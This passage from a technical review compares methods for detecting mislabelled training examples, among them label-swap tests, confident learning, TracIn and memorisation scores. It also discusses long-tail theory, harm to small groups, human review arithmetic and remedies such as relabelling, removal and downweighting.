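| Food-101N, web (19%) | 0.807 | 0.816 | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.876 | – |
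| CIFAR-10, symmetric (20%) | 0.912 | 0.929 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric (58%) | 0.734 | 0.757 | 0.842 | 0.984 | 0.995 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric (20%) | 0.822 | 0.809 | 0.909 | 0.919 | 0.992 | – |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric (40%) | 0.584 | 0.590 | 0.709 | 0.691 | 0.935 | – |

Self-influence from the final model was no better than the loss, even though it takes more computation. In all 22 combinations of network and label set, the label-swap test was the best of the scores that use only the final model. Its average AUC was 0.949 and TracIn's was 0.935, but the difference was not statistically significant.

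The result for plain loss after epoch 2 is the most useful one for anyone who controls the training. Li and colleagues reported this loss for eight combinations, and in seven of them it beat the label-swap test on the final model. One early checkpoint and one forward pass per image may therefore be enough to find wrong labels, at least for a network pretrained on ImageNet. The label-swap test is most useful when nobody saved that checkpoint.

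The flags are precise but incomplete. On the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, the test flagged 72% of the wrong labels with a precision of 97%. On CIFAR-100N it flagged only 45% of them. The share of examples that a detector flags relates to the true error rate by

share flagged = true error rate × recall / precision

When 39.4% of labels are wrong, a method with a recall of 0.72 and a precision of 0.97 flags 29% of all labels. An auditor who reads this share as the error rate will underestimate how many labels are wrong.

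The nearest other class can also suggest a correction. It was the true class for 39–93% of the wrong labels, depending on the dataset and network, with a median of 73%. But the class averages need enough examples. On CIFAR-10N, 500 images gave about the same AUC as all 50,000. On CIFAR-100N, 500 images gave an AUC of at most 0.80, and 5,000 images (about 50 per class) were needed to come close to the full-dataset result.

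### Cost, and the comparison with confident learning

With ViT-S on one RTX 4090 (a consumer GPU), the original training took about half an hour, and the label-swap test took 14 seconds for 5,000 images. Confident learning took about 23 minutes because it needed four more models, each trained for 10 epochs. Li and colleagues describe this as about 100 times as long as their test. However, confident learning scored all 50,000 images in that time, and the label-swap test takes 146 seconds for 50,000, so confident learning takes closer to nine times as long for a full audit.

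Over the 11 label sets, confident learning had an average AUC of 0.969 and the label-swap test had 0.958, but the difference was not significant. The label-swap test's flags were more precise (94% against 85%), but confident learning usually found more of the errors. On CIFAR-10H, the label-swap test flagged 24% of the wrong labels, while confident learning flagged about 65%, judging by its reported precision and the share of labels it flagged.

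The label-swap test also works when the data's owner can't share it. The owner computes the gradients and sends the auditor 2K + 4 numbers per example for K classes (24 for CIFAR-10), plus a few totals per class. Li and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct images from these numbers. Out of 1,000 candidates, the correct image was closest to the reconstruction in 0.67% of cases, compared with 0.1% by chance and 3.0% using the network's final features. The numbers therefore contain a little information about individual images, but less than the final features do.

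### Results on text

All the scores were less accurate on average when Li and colleagues fine-tuned three language models to classify text. They used news articles, 38% of which people had labelled wrongly, and three standard language tasks with 40% of labels changed at random. Over nine combinations of model and dataset, the label-swap test averaged an AUC of 0.723. The other scores from the final model averaged 0.53–0.58, not far above chance, while TracIn averaged 0.760.

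On the news articles, TracIn reached an AUC of about 0.84 with every model, while the label-swap test ranged from 0.72 to 0.78. For one model that judged whether two questions were duplicates, the label-swap test's AUC varied from 0.60 to 0.84 across five training runs. Once a model had fitted the wrong labels, the test usually flagged only 1–12% of examples, although about 40% were mislabelled.

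### Retraining without the flagged examples

Li and colleagues also removed the flagged examples and trained again with the same settings. As a control, they removed the same number of examples at random. The table shows test accuracy for ViT-S.

| Labels | No removal | Random removal | Highest loss removed | Label-swap flags removed | Confident learning flags removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, noisiest | 72.1% | 73.0% | 81.0% | 89.1% | 90.5% |
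| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric | 48.1% | 49.9% | 75.5% | 94.7% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-100N | 68.9% | 68.9% | 73.0% | 75.7% | 78.9% |
| Food-101N | 80.3% | 79.9% | 81.4% | 82.2% | 82.3% |

Across both networks and all the label sets, removing the examples flagged by label-swap raised accuracy by 11.6 percentage points on average, while removing random examples changed it by less than 2 points in either direction. The improvement therefore came from removing those particular examples, not from having a smaller dataset. When all the labels were correct, removing the few flagged examples changed accuracy by at most 0.13 points.

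Many users would see smaller gains than these, because the baseline networks had trained long enough to fit the wrong labels, which lowered their test accuracy. Stopping training earlier would have avoided some of that harm without removing any examples, but the retraining comparison does not include early stopping.

### How far to trust a comparison by a method's inventors

Li and colleagues tested their own method and chose conditions that suit it, with long training and only the final model available. They left out SimiFeat because it relies on a separate encoder, and did not test area under the margin (AUM) or cumulative sample loss. Ravikumar and colleagues and Panda and colleagues also reported good results for their own scores.

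The same method can also perform very differently in two studies. Ravikumar and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.855 for confident learning on CIFAR-10 with 10% symmetric noise, while Li and colleagues measured 0.998 with 20%. Li and colleagues' networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which probably made their held-out predictions much better.

In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) compared detectors more systematically by splitting each into three choices: whether the model trains on the example being checked, how to measure disagreement with its label, and how to combine those measurements across epochs. They tested the combinations on five image datasets and seven tabular ones.

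The performance measure assumes that a reviewer reads exactly as many examples as there are wrong labels. If 10,000 of 50,000 labels are wrong and the detector's top 10,000 examples include 8,500 of them, the detector misses 15% of the wrong labels. Precision and recall are always equal under this assumption (here, both are 85%), so one number is enough to compare methods.

No method won everywhere. The most reliable choice was to average each class's predicted probability over all epochs and then compute

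score = ln(highest average probability of any other class / average probability of the given label)

Pickler and colleagues proposed this combination, along with seven other new ones, so they too had a stake in the result. They also found that holding examples out of training did not consistently help. Most methods other than confident learning did better with predictions recorded while the model trained on those examples. These predictions include some from early epochs, before the model has fitted most wrong labels.

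### Two comparisons from 2023

The AQuA benchmark by Goswami and colleagues compares AUM, confident learning, SimiFeat and CINCER on images, text, tables and time series. CINCER uses a margin like AUM's and also shows a human expert training examples that explain why it flagged a label. Goswami and colleagues changed 2%, 10% or 40% of the labels in several ways and ranked the detectors by how well they separated wrong labels from right ones. SimiFeat came first, closely followed by CINCER, and confident learning came last.

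These rankings depend heavily on how many examples each method flagged. The benchmark uses a weighted F1 score, which averages the F1 for wrong labels and the F1 for right labels in proportion to how common each kind of label is. A detector that flags nothing gets full recall on the right labels, so its weighted F1 is 0.970 at 2% noise, 0.853 at 10% and 0.450 at 40%, an average of 0.758.

Under uniform noise, AUM scored between 0.733 and 0.760 on all 16 datasets in the results, which suggests that it often flagged almost nothing. SimiFeat did only slightly better, averaging 0.784. Confident learning averaged 0.537, so it must have raised many false alarms. Its lowest score was 0.163, on a crop dataset where the final classifier was poor even with the original labels. AQuA therefore shows that the default flags can be unreliable, but provides little evidence of how well each score ranks examples.

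Goswami and colleagues also trained classifiers on the cleaned data. The differences between detectors shrank, and only cleaning with confident learning gave results significantly different from no cleaning.

*An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* (Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues, 2023) tested a simpler detector called SEMD. It trains a logistic regression on features from a pretrained CLIP image encoder, averages the predictions over altered copies of each image, and applies confident learning's rules to the averages. The other methods in the table used the same encoder. The zero-shot version flags any image whose label differs from CLIP's top prediction. The last row is a calculated baseline.

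| Method | GPU-hours | F1, CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric | F1, CIFAR-100, 30% asymmetric | F1, CIFAR-10, human | F1, CIFAR-100, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 0.1 | 0.956 | 0.686 | 0.770 | 0.779 |
| SimiFeat | 2 | 0.968 | 0.723 | 0.884 | 0.770 |
| TracIn | 10 | 0.970 | 0.715 | 0.914 | 0.774 |
| Confident learning | 40 | 0.765 | 0.753 | 0.881 | 0.744 |
| SEMD | 2 | 0.971 | 0.851 | 0.866 | 0.739 |
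| Flagging every image | 0 | 0.750 | 0.462 | 0.294 | 0.573 |

With 60% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, confident learning on fully fine-tuned networks did barely better than flagging every image. Applying the same rules to a logistic regression gave a score of 0.971. Srikanth and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned networks overfitted the wrong labels, so the quality of the model mattered more here than the flagging rule.

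TracIn did best on the human labels of CIFAR-10. It ranks examples but doesn't determine how many to flag, so the researchers flagged as many as confident learning did. TracIn's F1 was substantially lower with other cut-offs. An auditor who copied this procedure would have to run both methods, which would take about 50 GPU-hours instead of 10.

Srikanth and colleagues then removed suspected errors from two datasets whose wrong labels had not been identified. CheXpert has 224,316 chest X-rays, which a program labelled from radiologists' reports, and METER-ML has 86,599 satellite and aerial images of sites that emit methane. Experts had labelled the test sets.

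Removing labels helped most when the training set was small. With 5% of the training data, the AUC of the final classifier rose by 3.3 points for enlarged hearts and 6.1 points for landfills, but fell by 0.5 points for fluid in the lungs. With more data, it rose or fell only slightly for individual classes. The best strategy used a correctly labelled validation set, which many auditors don't have, to determine how many labels to remove from each class.

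### The memorisation score at equal compute

No published study appears to have compared the full subsampled memorisation score with faster detectors at equal compute. None of the comparisons above includes it as a detector. Ravikumar and colleagues used Feldman and Zhang's published scores only to check how closely other scores matched them.

With little compute, the memorisation score would probably do badly. Four-fold confident learning takes about as much compute as three full training runs, which is also enough to train six models on random halves of the data. Each example would then be left out of three models on average, so its held-out match rate could take only a few values. About one example in 32 would be in all six halves or in none, and would have no score. Confident learning gives every example a held-out probability, which allows finer distinctions.

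With a lot of compute, memorisation scores and confident learning should rank examples similarly. Training 500 models on half of the data each takes as much compute as about 83 repetitions of four-fold confident learning. If the models fit nearly all their training labels, the memorisation score ranks examples by held-out predictions, as would an average over those repetitions. A fair test would also have to include the early loss averaged over 250 training runs.

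### Errors that follow a pattern

The largest differences between detectors appear when many errors follow the same pattern. In the CIFAR-100 test with asymmetric noise, Li and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in every class to another class in the same group, such as from one kind of tree to another. TracIn's AUC fell to 0.709 and confident learning's to 0.691, while the label-swap test still reached 0.935.

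A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a network has learned how often each label goes with each kind of image, but has not yet fitted individual examples. With 40% wrong labels, it gives every image's true class a probability of 0.6. The remaining 0.4 is either spread over the other 99 classes or all on one of them. For the last two rows of the table, suppose also that models trained without an example predict each class with these probabilities, and that models trained with it always predict its given label.

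| | Symmetric noise, 100 classes | Asymmetric noise |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a particular wrong label | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Loss on a right label | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Loss on a wrong label | 5.51 | 0.92 |
| Memorisation score of a right label | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Memorisation score of a wrong label | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Under asymmetric noise, the gap in loss shrinks from 5 to 0.4, which is small enough for ordinary differences between easy and hard images to hide it. The memorisation scores also move closer together.

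Confident learning flagged 47% of the CIFAR-100 images, and only 56% of its flags were right. The label-swap test found about as many of the errors, and 95% of its flags were right. It probably stayed accurate because correct pairings of image and label still outnumbered wrong ones in every class, so the average allocations remained useful. Li and colleagues did not report the early loss for this test, so it is unclear whether that method, which takes the least compute, would have failed too.

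Some human errors are also hard to find. In CIFAR-100N, 35% of the wrong labels are in the same class group as the true label. With ViT-S, the label-swap test found 28% of these and 54% of the other errors. In CIFAR-10H, 62% of the wrong labels were on images where fewer than 90% of the annotators had chosen the true class. The test found 11–18% of the errors on those images and 39% of the rest.

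### Using correctly labelled examples to find biased labels

*Labelling bias* means label errors are more common in one group than another. Training on some of these errors can make the model more likely to fit the others, which lowers each error's self-influence, but together they cause mistakes on new examples from that group. An auditor with a correctly labelled test set can therefore look for training examples that made those mistakes more likely.

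*Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) tested influence functions on the MNIST digits 4 and 9. The researchers relabelled 20% of the 9s as 4s, which gave about 1,190 wrong labels among 11,791 images. For each training image, they averaged its estimated influence on the loss of every misclassified test image. At a cut-off of 0.5, they found almost 90% of the wrong labels and flagged only 0.4% of the correct ones. These rates imply that about 96% of the flagged labels were wrong. In practice, an auditor would have to choose the cut-off without knowing which labels were wrong.

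The results were much weaker on CheXpert, where Jørgensen and colleagues changed 20% of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs to negative. Mislabelled X-rays tended to have higher scores, but many correctly labelled ones did too. For one misclassified X-ray, three of the ten most harmful training images had wrong labels. If half of the X-rays were positive, one label in ten would be wrong, and ten images chosen at random would include at least three wrong labels about 7% of the time. The researchers computed the Hessian for only the last layer of this network, which they suggest may have made the scores less reliable.

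The choice of what to measure on the correctly labelled examples also matters. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* describes a test on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise and 5,000 trusted images. TracIn had an AUC of 0.501, no better than chance, when it was used to estimate each training image's effect on the trusted images' loss, and 0.716 when it was used to estimate the effect on the logit of the correct class. Influence functions with LiSSA did better with the loss (0.759) than with the logit (0.642).

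The top of the list was much better than you would expect from these AUCs. Of the examples TracIn ranked in the top 1%, 81% had wrong labels when it used the loss and 97% when it used the logit. Removing the top 10% and retraining raised test accuracy by 1.1 points with the loss and 3.2 points with the logit. A reviewer who can read only a few hundred examples should therefore compare methods by the share of wrong labels among the few hundred examples each method ranks highest.

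### Wrong labels on duplicates

Leave-one-out misses a wrong label if a second copy of the example has the same wrong label. Suppose a model predicts "chair" for two copies of a cat photograph if and only if it trained on at least one of them. The exact memorisation score of each copy is then 0.

The subsampled estimator does a little better, because some subsets leave out both copies. With 70% of the data in each subset:

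- Models that trained on the first copy always predict "chair".
- Of the models that did not, about 70% trained on the second copy and also predict "chair".
- The score is therefore 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

With c copies of an example, every other copy must also be missing from the subset, so the score is (1 − m/n)^(c − 1), where m/n is the share of the data in each subset.

| Copies with the same wrong label | Exact leave-one-out | Subsets of 70% | Subsets of 50% |
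|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

An auditor is unlikely to notice a score of 0.3. On CIFAR-100 with 70% subsets, the average over all images is about 0.28, so both copies would rank below thousands of correctly labelled images. Smaller subsets help, but they also raise the scores of rare images.

It is safer to search for near-duplicates first and treat each group as a single example, so that every subset includes all of the copies or none. The score for the mislabelled cat then returns to 1, however many copies there are.

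## Telling wrong labels from rare examples, and acting on the list

A list of suspicious examples from any detector mixes mislabelled examples with unusual ones that are labelled correctly, so deleting the whole list removes both. Feldman's *long-tail theory* explains why a model may need to memorise the unusual examples, and why the training data alone is often not enough to tell which examples are mislabelled.

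### The long-tail argument

In a long-tailed dataset, a few kinds of example are common and a great many are rare. Feldman treats each class as a mixture of *subpopulations*, such as trucks seen from the side and trucks seen from above. The mathematical model has three parts:

1. There are N subpopulations, and all members of a subpopulation have the same true label.
2. Nobody knows in advance how common a particular subpopulation is. Each one draws its frequency at random from a list of possible frequencies, and a final scaling makes them add up to 1.
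3. The training set is a random sample of n examples. Some subpopulations appear in it many times, some once and some not at all.

Suppose a dataset of n images contains a single truck seen from above, and the other trucks don't help the model to recognise it. If about one image in n shows a truck from above, similar images will keep turning up, and memorising this truck's label will help the model classify them. If only one image in a billion does, memorising the label makes almost no difference. The training set contains exactly one such image in both cases, so a learning algorithm can't distinguish them.

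Feldman's theorem gives the cost of not fitting these lone examples:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of lone examples that the model gets wrong

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that appears exactly once in the training set. If α is a subpopulation's frequency, the chance of seeing it exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

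where E is the average over the possible frequencies.

Feldman works this out for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and n = 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. Each one that the model doesn't fit adds about 0.47/n to the error. With ten classes, the lowest achievable error is about 15%, and a model that only guesses on these examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

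Another of Feldman's examples shows why a model can't memorise only the useful labels. Half of all images come from fairly rare subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1/n, and the other half from extremely rare ones, each with a frequency of 1/n². For n = 50,000, this gives:

| | Fairly rare | Extremely rare |
|---|---|---|
| Number of subpopulations | 25,000 | 1.25 billion |
| Lone examples in the training set | about 9,200 | about 25,000 |
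| Share of new images that these lone examples represent | 18% | 0.001% |

Only about a quarter of the lone examples are worth memorising, but these represent 18% of all new images. Since nothing in the data distinguishes them from the rest, a model has to memorise all 34,200 lone examples to get the full benefit.

The argument extends to wrong labels. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong, spread evenly over ten classes. The label on a lone example then has a 90% chance of being right, and each of the other nine classes has a chance of about 1%. Fitting the given label is therefore the best choice, even though it is wrong one time in ten. If a mislabelled example belongs to a subpopulation with many other members, the model can infer the right label from them, and Feldman notes that memorising the wrong one can do harm. These errors are also the easiest to detect.

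### What the theory assumes

Feldman's theorem assumes *coupling*, which means that a model's predictions for one member of a subpopulation resemble its predictions for the others. Without coupling, a model could learn the label of one truck seen from above and still misclassify every other such truck. If coupling is only partial, not fitting the example adds proportionally less error. Feldman proves that coupling holds for certain linear classifiers on very high-dimensional data, and argues that it probably holds for neural networks.

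The accuracy lost by ignoring lone examples also depends on the data. If no subpopulation has a frequency near 1/n, lone examples come almost entirely from extremely rare subpopulations, and ignoring them barely reduces accuracy. If an unusual example's label can be predicted from the rest of the data, the model can fit the example without memorising it.

The theory shows only that a learner can't always tell wrong labels from rare examples when it has nothing but the training set and general knowledge of the frequencies. A person looking at the photograph also has knowledge from outside the dataset, as does a model trained on other images.

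### What happens when the memorised examples go

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory by removing training examples that had high memorisation scores under their subsampled estimator. About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a score of 0.3 or more. Removing them reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for removing the same number at random. Feldman and Zhang's explanation is that most randomly chosen images are easy and add little that the others don't already provide.

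The difference of 0.8 points is modest because the removed images included errors as well as useful rare examples. But if the high-scoring images had been mostly harmful, removing them would have reduced accuracy less than removing random ones, or even raised it.

Feldman and Zhang also looked for the test images in CIFAR-100 that each memorised training image helps. They selected pairs of training and test images from the same class where the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised the chance of a correct prediction for the test image by at least 0.15. They found 1,015 pairs, covering 888 test images. For 774 of these test images, only one training image had that much influence.

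They then trained 100 networks on all the data and 100 without the training images in these pairs:

| Test images | Accuracy with all training images | Accuracy without the training images in the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.06% | 73.52% |
| The 888 in the pairs | 72.14% | 45.38% |

The experiment removed at most 1,015 training images, or 2% of the data, and accuracy fell by 2.54 points. Removing a random 30% of the data, or 15,000 images, lowered accuracy by only about 3.7 points. The 888 test images that matched the removed training images account for 2.38 of the 2.54 points, so nearly all the benefit of those training images was to the test images they matched.

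These results probably overstate the loss on new images, because Feldman and Zhang used the same test images to choose the pairs and to measure the damage. The pairs also included near-identical pictures and photographs taken together. These accounted for almost all influences above 0.4, but more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4. The images in most of the remaining pairs looked very similar but did not come from the same set of photographs.

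Deleting all examples with high memorisation scores is a mistake unless other evidence shows that most of them are mislabelled. High scores are also an unreliable measure of an example's value, because suppliers can craft data to inflate them, as *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* shows.

### Effects on small groups

Deletion is likely to do more harm to groups with few examples. Feldman calculates what happens when a model can't memorise any label with a score above 0.5. The calculation assumes ten classes and a Zipf distribution within each group:

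| Group | Training examples | Subpopulations | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 50,000 | 5,000 | 1.5 |
| Small | 10,000 | 5,000 | 3.5 |
| Large but more varied | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.1 |

The same limit harms the small group more than twice as much, because more of its subpopulations appear only once. Deleting high-scoring examples should have a similar effect, since a model can't fit a label that isn't in its training data.

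A detector with a low overall false-alarm rate can still wrongly flag a large share of a small group. Suppose 1,000 of 50,000 correctly labelled images come from such a group. If the detector wrongly flags 30% of that group and 4.5% of the rest, its overall false-alarm rate is about 5%. Deleting every flagged image would remove 300 of the group's 1,000 images.

Detectors based on the loss may well behave like this. *Waterbirds* is a dataset of bird photographs in which most land birds appear against land and most waterbirds against water. Networks learn the background first, so a land bird on water has a high loss even if the bird is easy to recognise. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* proves a version of this for a simplified network with two classes. If the background is a strong enough clue, the expected loss early in training is above ln 2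 (the loss from guessing) for the minority group and below it for the majority. The argument covers the loss at one epoch, cumulative loss and area under the margin.

Memorising an example from a small group doesn't always help the rest of the group. *FairDropout* (2025) reports that networks are more prone to memorise minority-group examples, such as blond men in a collection of celebrity photographs. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) altered the neurons that mattered most for minority-group examples. This changed the group's accuracy much more on training images than on test images, which suggests that those neurons mostly stored individual training images. Deleting such images might lower the group's accuracy less than Feldman's calculation implies, but an auditor would have to test this.

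A related problem occurs in *data pruning*, which shrinks a dataset to save computation. *DRoP* (2024) compared common pruning scores, including early gradient norms and forgetting events, and found that pruning with them greatly widened the accuracy gaps between classes. These results may not carry over directly to an audit, which would discard the hardest examples, because pruning often discards the easiest. Even so, removing examples using a score that ignores group membership can change the balance between groups.

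In a survey of trustworthy machine learning, Li and colleagues argue that privacy methods designed to stop models memorising errors also suppress atypical examples that matter for fairness.

### Does the example help any test example?

A memorised training image that improves predictions for correctly labelled test images is probably worth keeping. An auditor who has used the subsampled estimator can check this without training more models. A reasonable start is to select the pairs of training and test images whose influence is at least 0.15, Feldman and Zhang's cut-off, and then look at them.

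Finding no such test image is weak evidence of an error. In Feldman and Zhang's CIFAR-100 experiments, 18,099 training images had memorisation scores above 0.25, but at most 1,015 of them (6%) appeared in the pairs. *SoK* makes the same point about the theory, noting that models are likely to memorise every example from the tail but that only some of these examples significantly affect a test example.

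The size of the test set explains part of this. If a subpopulation makes up one in 50,000 images, a test set of 10,000 has only an 18% chance of containing a member of it, so most useful examples this rare would have no matching test image. Rare examples may also help less directly. According to *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, memorising them can help a model with new combinations of rare features, and a search for similar-looking test images could miss that benefit.

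A positive result can also mislead, because training on a mislabelled photograph raises measured accuracy if the test set contains a copy with the same wrong label. The auditor should remove near-duplicates between the training and test sets and check the test labels in the pairs with the strongest influence.

### Does another label fit better?

Held-out predictions can show whether the other examples support a different label. Here are some invented results from 20 models that did not train on the image in question:

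| Image | Given label | Held-out predictions | Memorisation score if every model fits its training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Chair | 19 cat, 1 dog | 1.00 |
| Truck seen from above | Truck | 8 ship, 7 aeroplane, 5 truck | 0.75 |
| Leopard with faint spots | Leopard | 18 lion, 2 leopard | 0.90 |

The models' predictions agree on "cat" for the image labelled "chair", so that label is probably wrong. Their predictions for the truck differ, which suggests that the image is unusual but doesn't suggest a particular correction. This check fails on the leopard, which is labelled correctly, because the image resembles a more common kind of animal and the predictions agree on that wrong label.

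*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) finds a similar difference during training. *Entropy* measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the classes. It stays high for mislabelled images but can also be high for difficult images with correct labels, so entropy alone can't separate them. Comparing the model's prediction with the given label is more informative. Throughout training, the two mostly disagree for mislabelled images, while they agree some of the time for difficult, correctly labelled ones.

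Even unanimous disagreement with a label doesn't prove it wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which people had since relabelled. All 66 classifiers missed the original label of 1,892 images. Of the 1,833 for which the new annotations were clear:

- 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all validation images.
- 26% had a right label but showed several labelled objects.
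- 11% had a right label and a single labelled object, and no classifier named a class that was present.

Many of the false alarms were images with several objects. If a photograph labelled "desk" also shows a laptop, "laptop" may be a better label even though "desk" is correct. The classifiers' answers were still useful as suggestions, because for 71% of the images at least one classifier named a class that was present.

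Some studies change the labels of difficult examples to see whether training improves. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) tried this on preference data, in which each label records which of two answers a person preferred. Reversing the labels of the most difficult 40% of examples did not prevent the drop in performance that these examples caused. This suggests that wrong labels were not the main problem, but a substantial minority could still have been wrong, because reversing every label reduces the number of errors only if more than half were wrong.

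### Human review

A reviewer can often tell a wrong label from a rare example at a glance, since an unusual truck is still recognisable as a truck. Human review is therefore the best way to separate the two, but it isn't always right.

Guo compared two independent relabellings of ImageNet's validation set. In ReImageNet, people drew a box around every noticeable object and labelled it from scratch. In ReaL, people accepted or rejected classes proposed by a set of models. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label was right for 86% of images. The original label is wrong for 11.1% of images according to ReImageNet and 15.7% according to ReaL, so only about 6.4% of labels are wrong according to both. Roughly four in ten of the labels that are wrong according to ReImageNet are therefore right according to ReaL.

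Checking labels with a model instead of people saves time but may miss more errors. Guo had one person label a sample from ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an older classifier had misclassified, without seeing the original labels. Based on this person's answers, an estimated 10% of the original labels were wrong (95% interval 5–16%). Two models that interpret images and text found errors in only 4.0% of the labels and missed most of the errors the person found.

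Reviewers should ideally choose a label before they see the given one, so that it doesn't sway them. They also need the option to say that several labels are acceptable, or that they can't tell. Forcing a choice between the given label and the model's suggestion would turn ambiguous images into errors or corrections more or less at random. Reviewers without specialist knowledge may reject rare but correct diagnoses when they check images that require it, such as X-rays.

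### The arithmetic of a review

The label error rate determines how long a review takes and how many wrong labels it finds. Suppose a detector flags 80% of the wrong labels and 5% of the right ones in a dataset of 50,000 examples. The last two columns assume 67 seconds per label, the average for the experts in Northcutt and colleagues' ImageNet review.

| Share of labels that are wrong | Wrong labels flagged | Right labels flagged | Precision | Total review time | Time per error found |
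|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8,000 | 2,000 | 80% | 186 hours | 1.4 minutes |
| 5% | 2,000 | 2,375 | 46% | 81 hours | 2.4 minutes |
| 1% | 400 | 2,475 | 14% | 54 hours | 8 minutes |

At a 1% error rate, six out of seven flags are false alarms. The list still saves a lot of work, because a reviewer who checked labels at random would need almost two hours to find one error. But deleting every flagged example without review would discard 2,475 correct labels along with 400 wrong ones.

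Reviewers' mistakes also matter more when wrong labels are rare. Suppose reviewers reject 5% of the correct labels they see. At a 20% label error rate, they would wrongly change 100 correct labels while fixing up to 8,000 wrong ones. At 1%, they would wrongly change about 124 while fixing at most 400. Having a second reviewer check every proposed change would prevent many of these mistakes, and the second reviewer would have far fewer labels to check than the first.

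To find out which row of the table applies, the auditor can check a random sample of labels before starting on the list. If 20 of 400 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. Reviewers can then work down the ranking in batches of, say, 100 and record the error rate in each. Once a batch's error rate is barely higher than the random sample's, the ranking is no longer useful for finding errors.

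### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on what the review finds:

| Finding | Usual remedy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, with a clear replacement | Relabel | The new label may also be wrong |
| Wrong label, with no suitable class | Remove | The dataset loses a rare input |
| Several acceptable labels | Downweight, or divide the label between classes | The model may learn too little from difficult cases |
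| Right label on an unusual example | Keep | None, if the reviewer is right |
| No review yet | Keep, or downweight | Errors stay in the data |

*Relabelling* keeps the example and corrects what the model learns from it, so it is the best remedy when the new label is reliable. Studies of detectors often assume that it always is. Pickler and colleagues do so in their benchmark, but acknowledge that in practice relabelling may leave errors uncorrected or introduce new ones.

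Automatic relabelling is only safe when most of the flags are right. Suppose an auditor accepts every suggestion for 1,000 flagged examples and 73% of the suggestions for wrong labels are correct, the median for the label-swap test of Li and colleagues:

| Precision of the flags | Wrong labels before | Wrong labels after automatic relabelling | Right labels lost if the auditor removes all 1,000 |
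|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 940 | 314 | 60 |
| 46% | 460 | 664 | 540 |
| 14% | 140 | 898 | 860 |

Automatic relabelling reduces the number of errors only when P is above 1/(1 + s), where P is the precision and s is the share of wrong labels for which the suggestion is correct. For s = 0.73, P must be above 58%.

*Removing* an example avoids the need for a new label, so it suits off-topic images and wrong labels that nobody can correct. Little is lost if the training set has many similar examples. But removal may leave the model with no example of a rare kind, so rare examples justify more time spent finding the right label.

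*Downweighting* multiplies an example's loss by a number below 1, so that the example has less effect on training. This is useful when the auditor can't review everything, because downweighting a good example by mistake does less damage than deleting it. But a small weight may only make the network memorise a wrong label more slowly, since it can still fit the label if it trains for long enough.

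Automatic downweighting also tends to penalise rare examples. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) notes that methods favouring examples with a low early loss may be biased towards easy ones. The blurry loss of Pellegrino and colleagues not only ignores some doubtful labels but trains the model against others. It pushes a label's probability down further whenever that probability is below e^(−1/γ), where γ is the power in the loss. With γ = 0.5, the cut-off is about 0.14, so if the model gave a correct "leopard" label a probability of 0.1, training would push that probability lower. Pellegrino and colleagues recommend starting with the ordinary loss, because predictions at the start of training are meaningless and the new losses would suppress many correct labels.

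The auditor should *keep* an example when a reviewer confirms its label, and record the decision, because the next audit will probably flag the same example again. A group of confirmed but rare examples also shows where more data would help. For example, a few more images of trucks seen from above would improve predictions for that subpopulation and make its wrong labels easier to detect.

Correcting the dataset doesn't change a model already trained on it. Retraining is the most reliable way to apply the corrections. *Machine unlearning* instead adjusts the existing model to remove the effect of chosen examples, often in a few epochs. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) compares five unlearning methods on four kinds of synthetic label noise and one real dataset. An auditor who chooses unlearning should check that the model no longer predicts the wrong labels and that its accuracy on similar, correctly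 labelled examples has not fallen.

### Checking the remedy by retraining

A retraining check can show whether the chosen remedy helps:

1. Prepare a test set with labels that people have checked. Choose which test labels to check at random or check them all, because correcting only those that the detector flags could favour the detector.
2. Train one group of models on the original data and another on the data after the remedy.
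3. As a control, train a third group after removing the same number of examples at random.
4. Use the same settings and the same seeds for all three groups.
5. Compare accuracy overall, for each class and for any groups that the auditor can identify.

Removing examples with label-swap flags did better than random removal in Li and colleagues' experiments, where most of the flagged examples had wrong labels. Removing high-scoring images did worse than random removal in Feldman and Zhang's experiments, where the list included nearly a third of the dataset.

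If far more of the flagged examples come from some classes than from others, the auditor can make the control stricter by randomly removing as many examples from each class as were flagged in it. Otherwise, a change in accuracy may come from the new class balance. It is also useful to compare relabelling the flagged examples with removing them. If relabelling does no better, the new labels are adding little.

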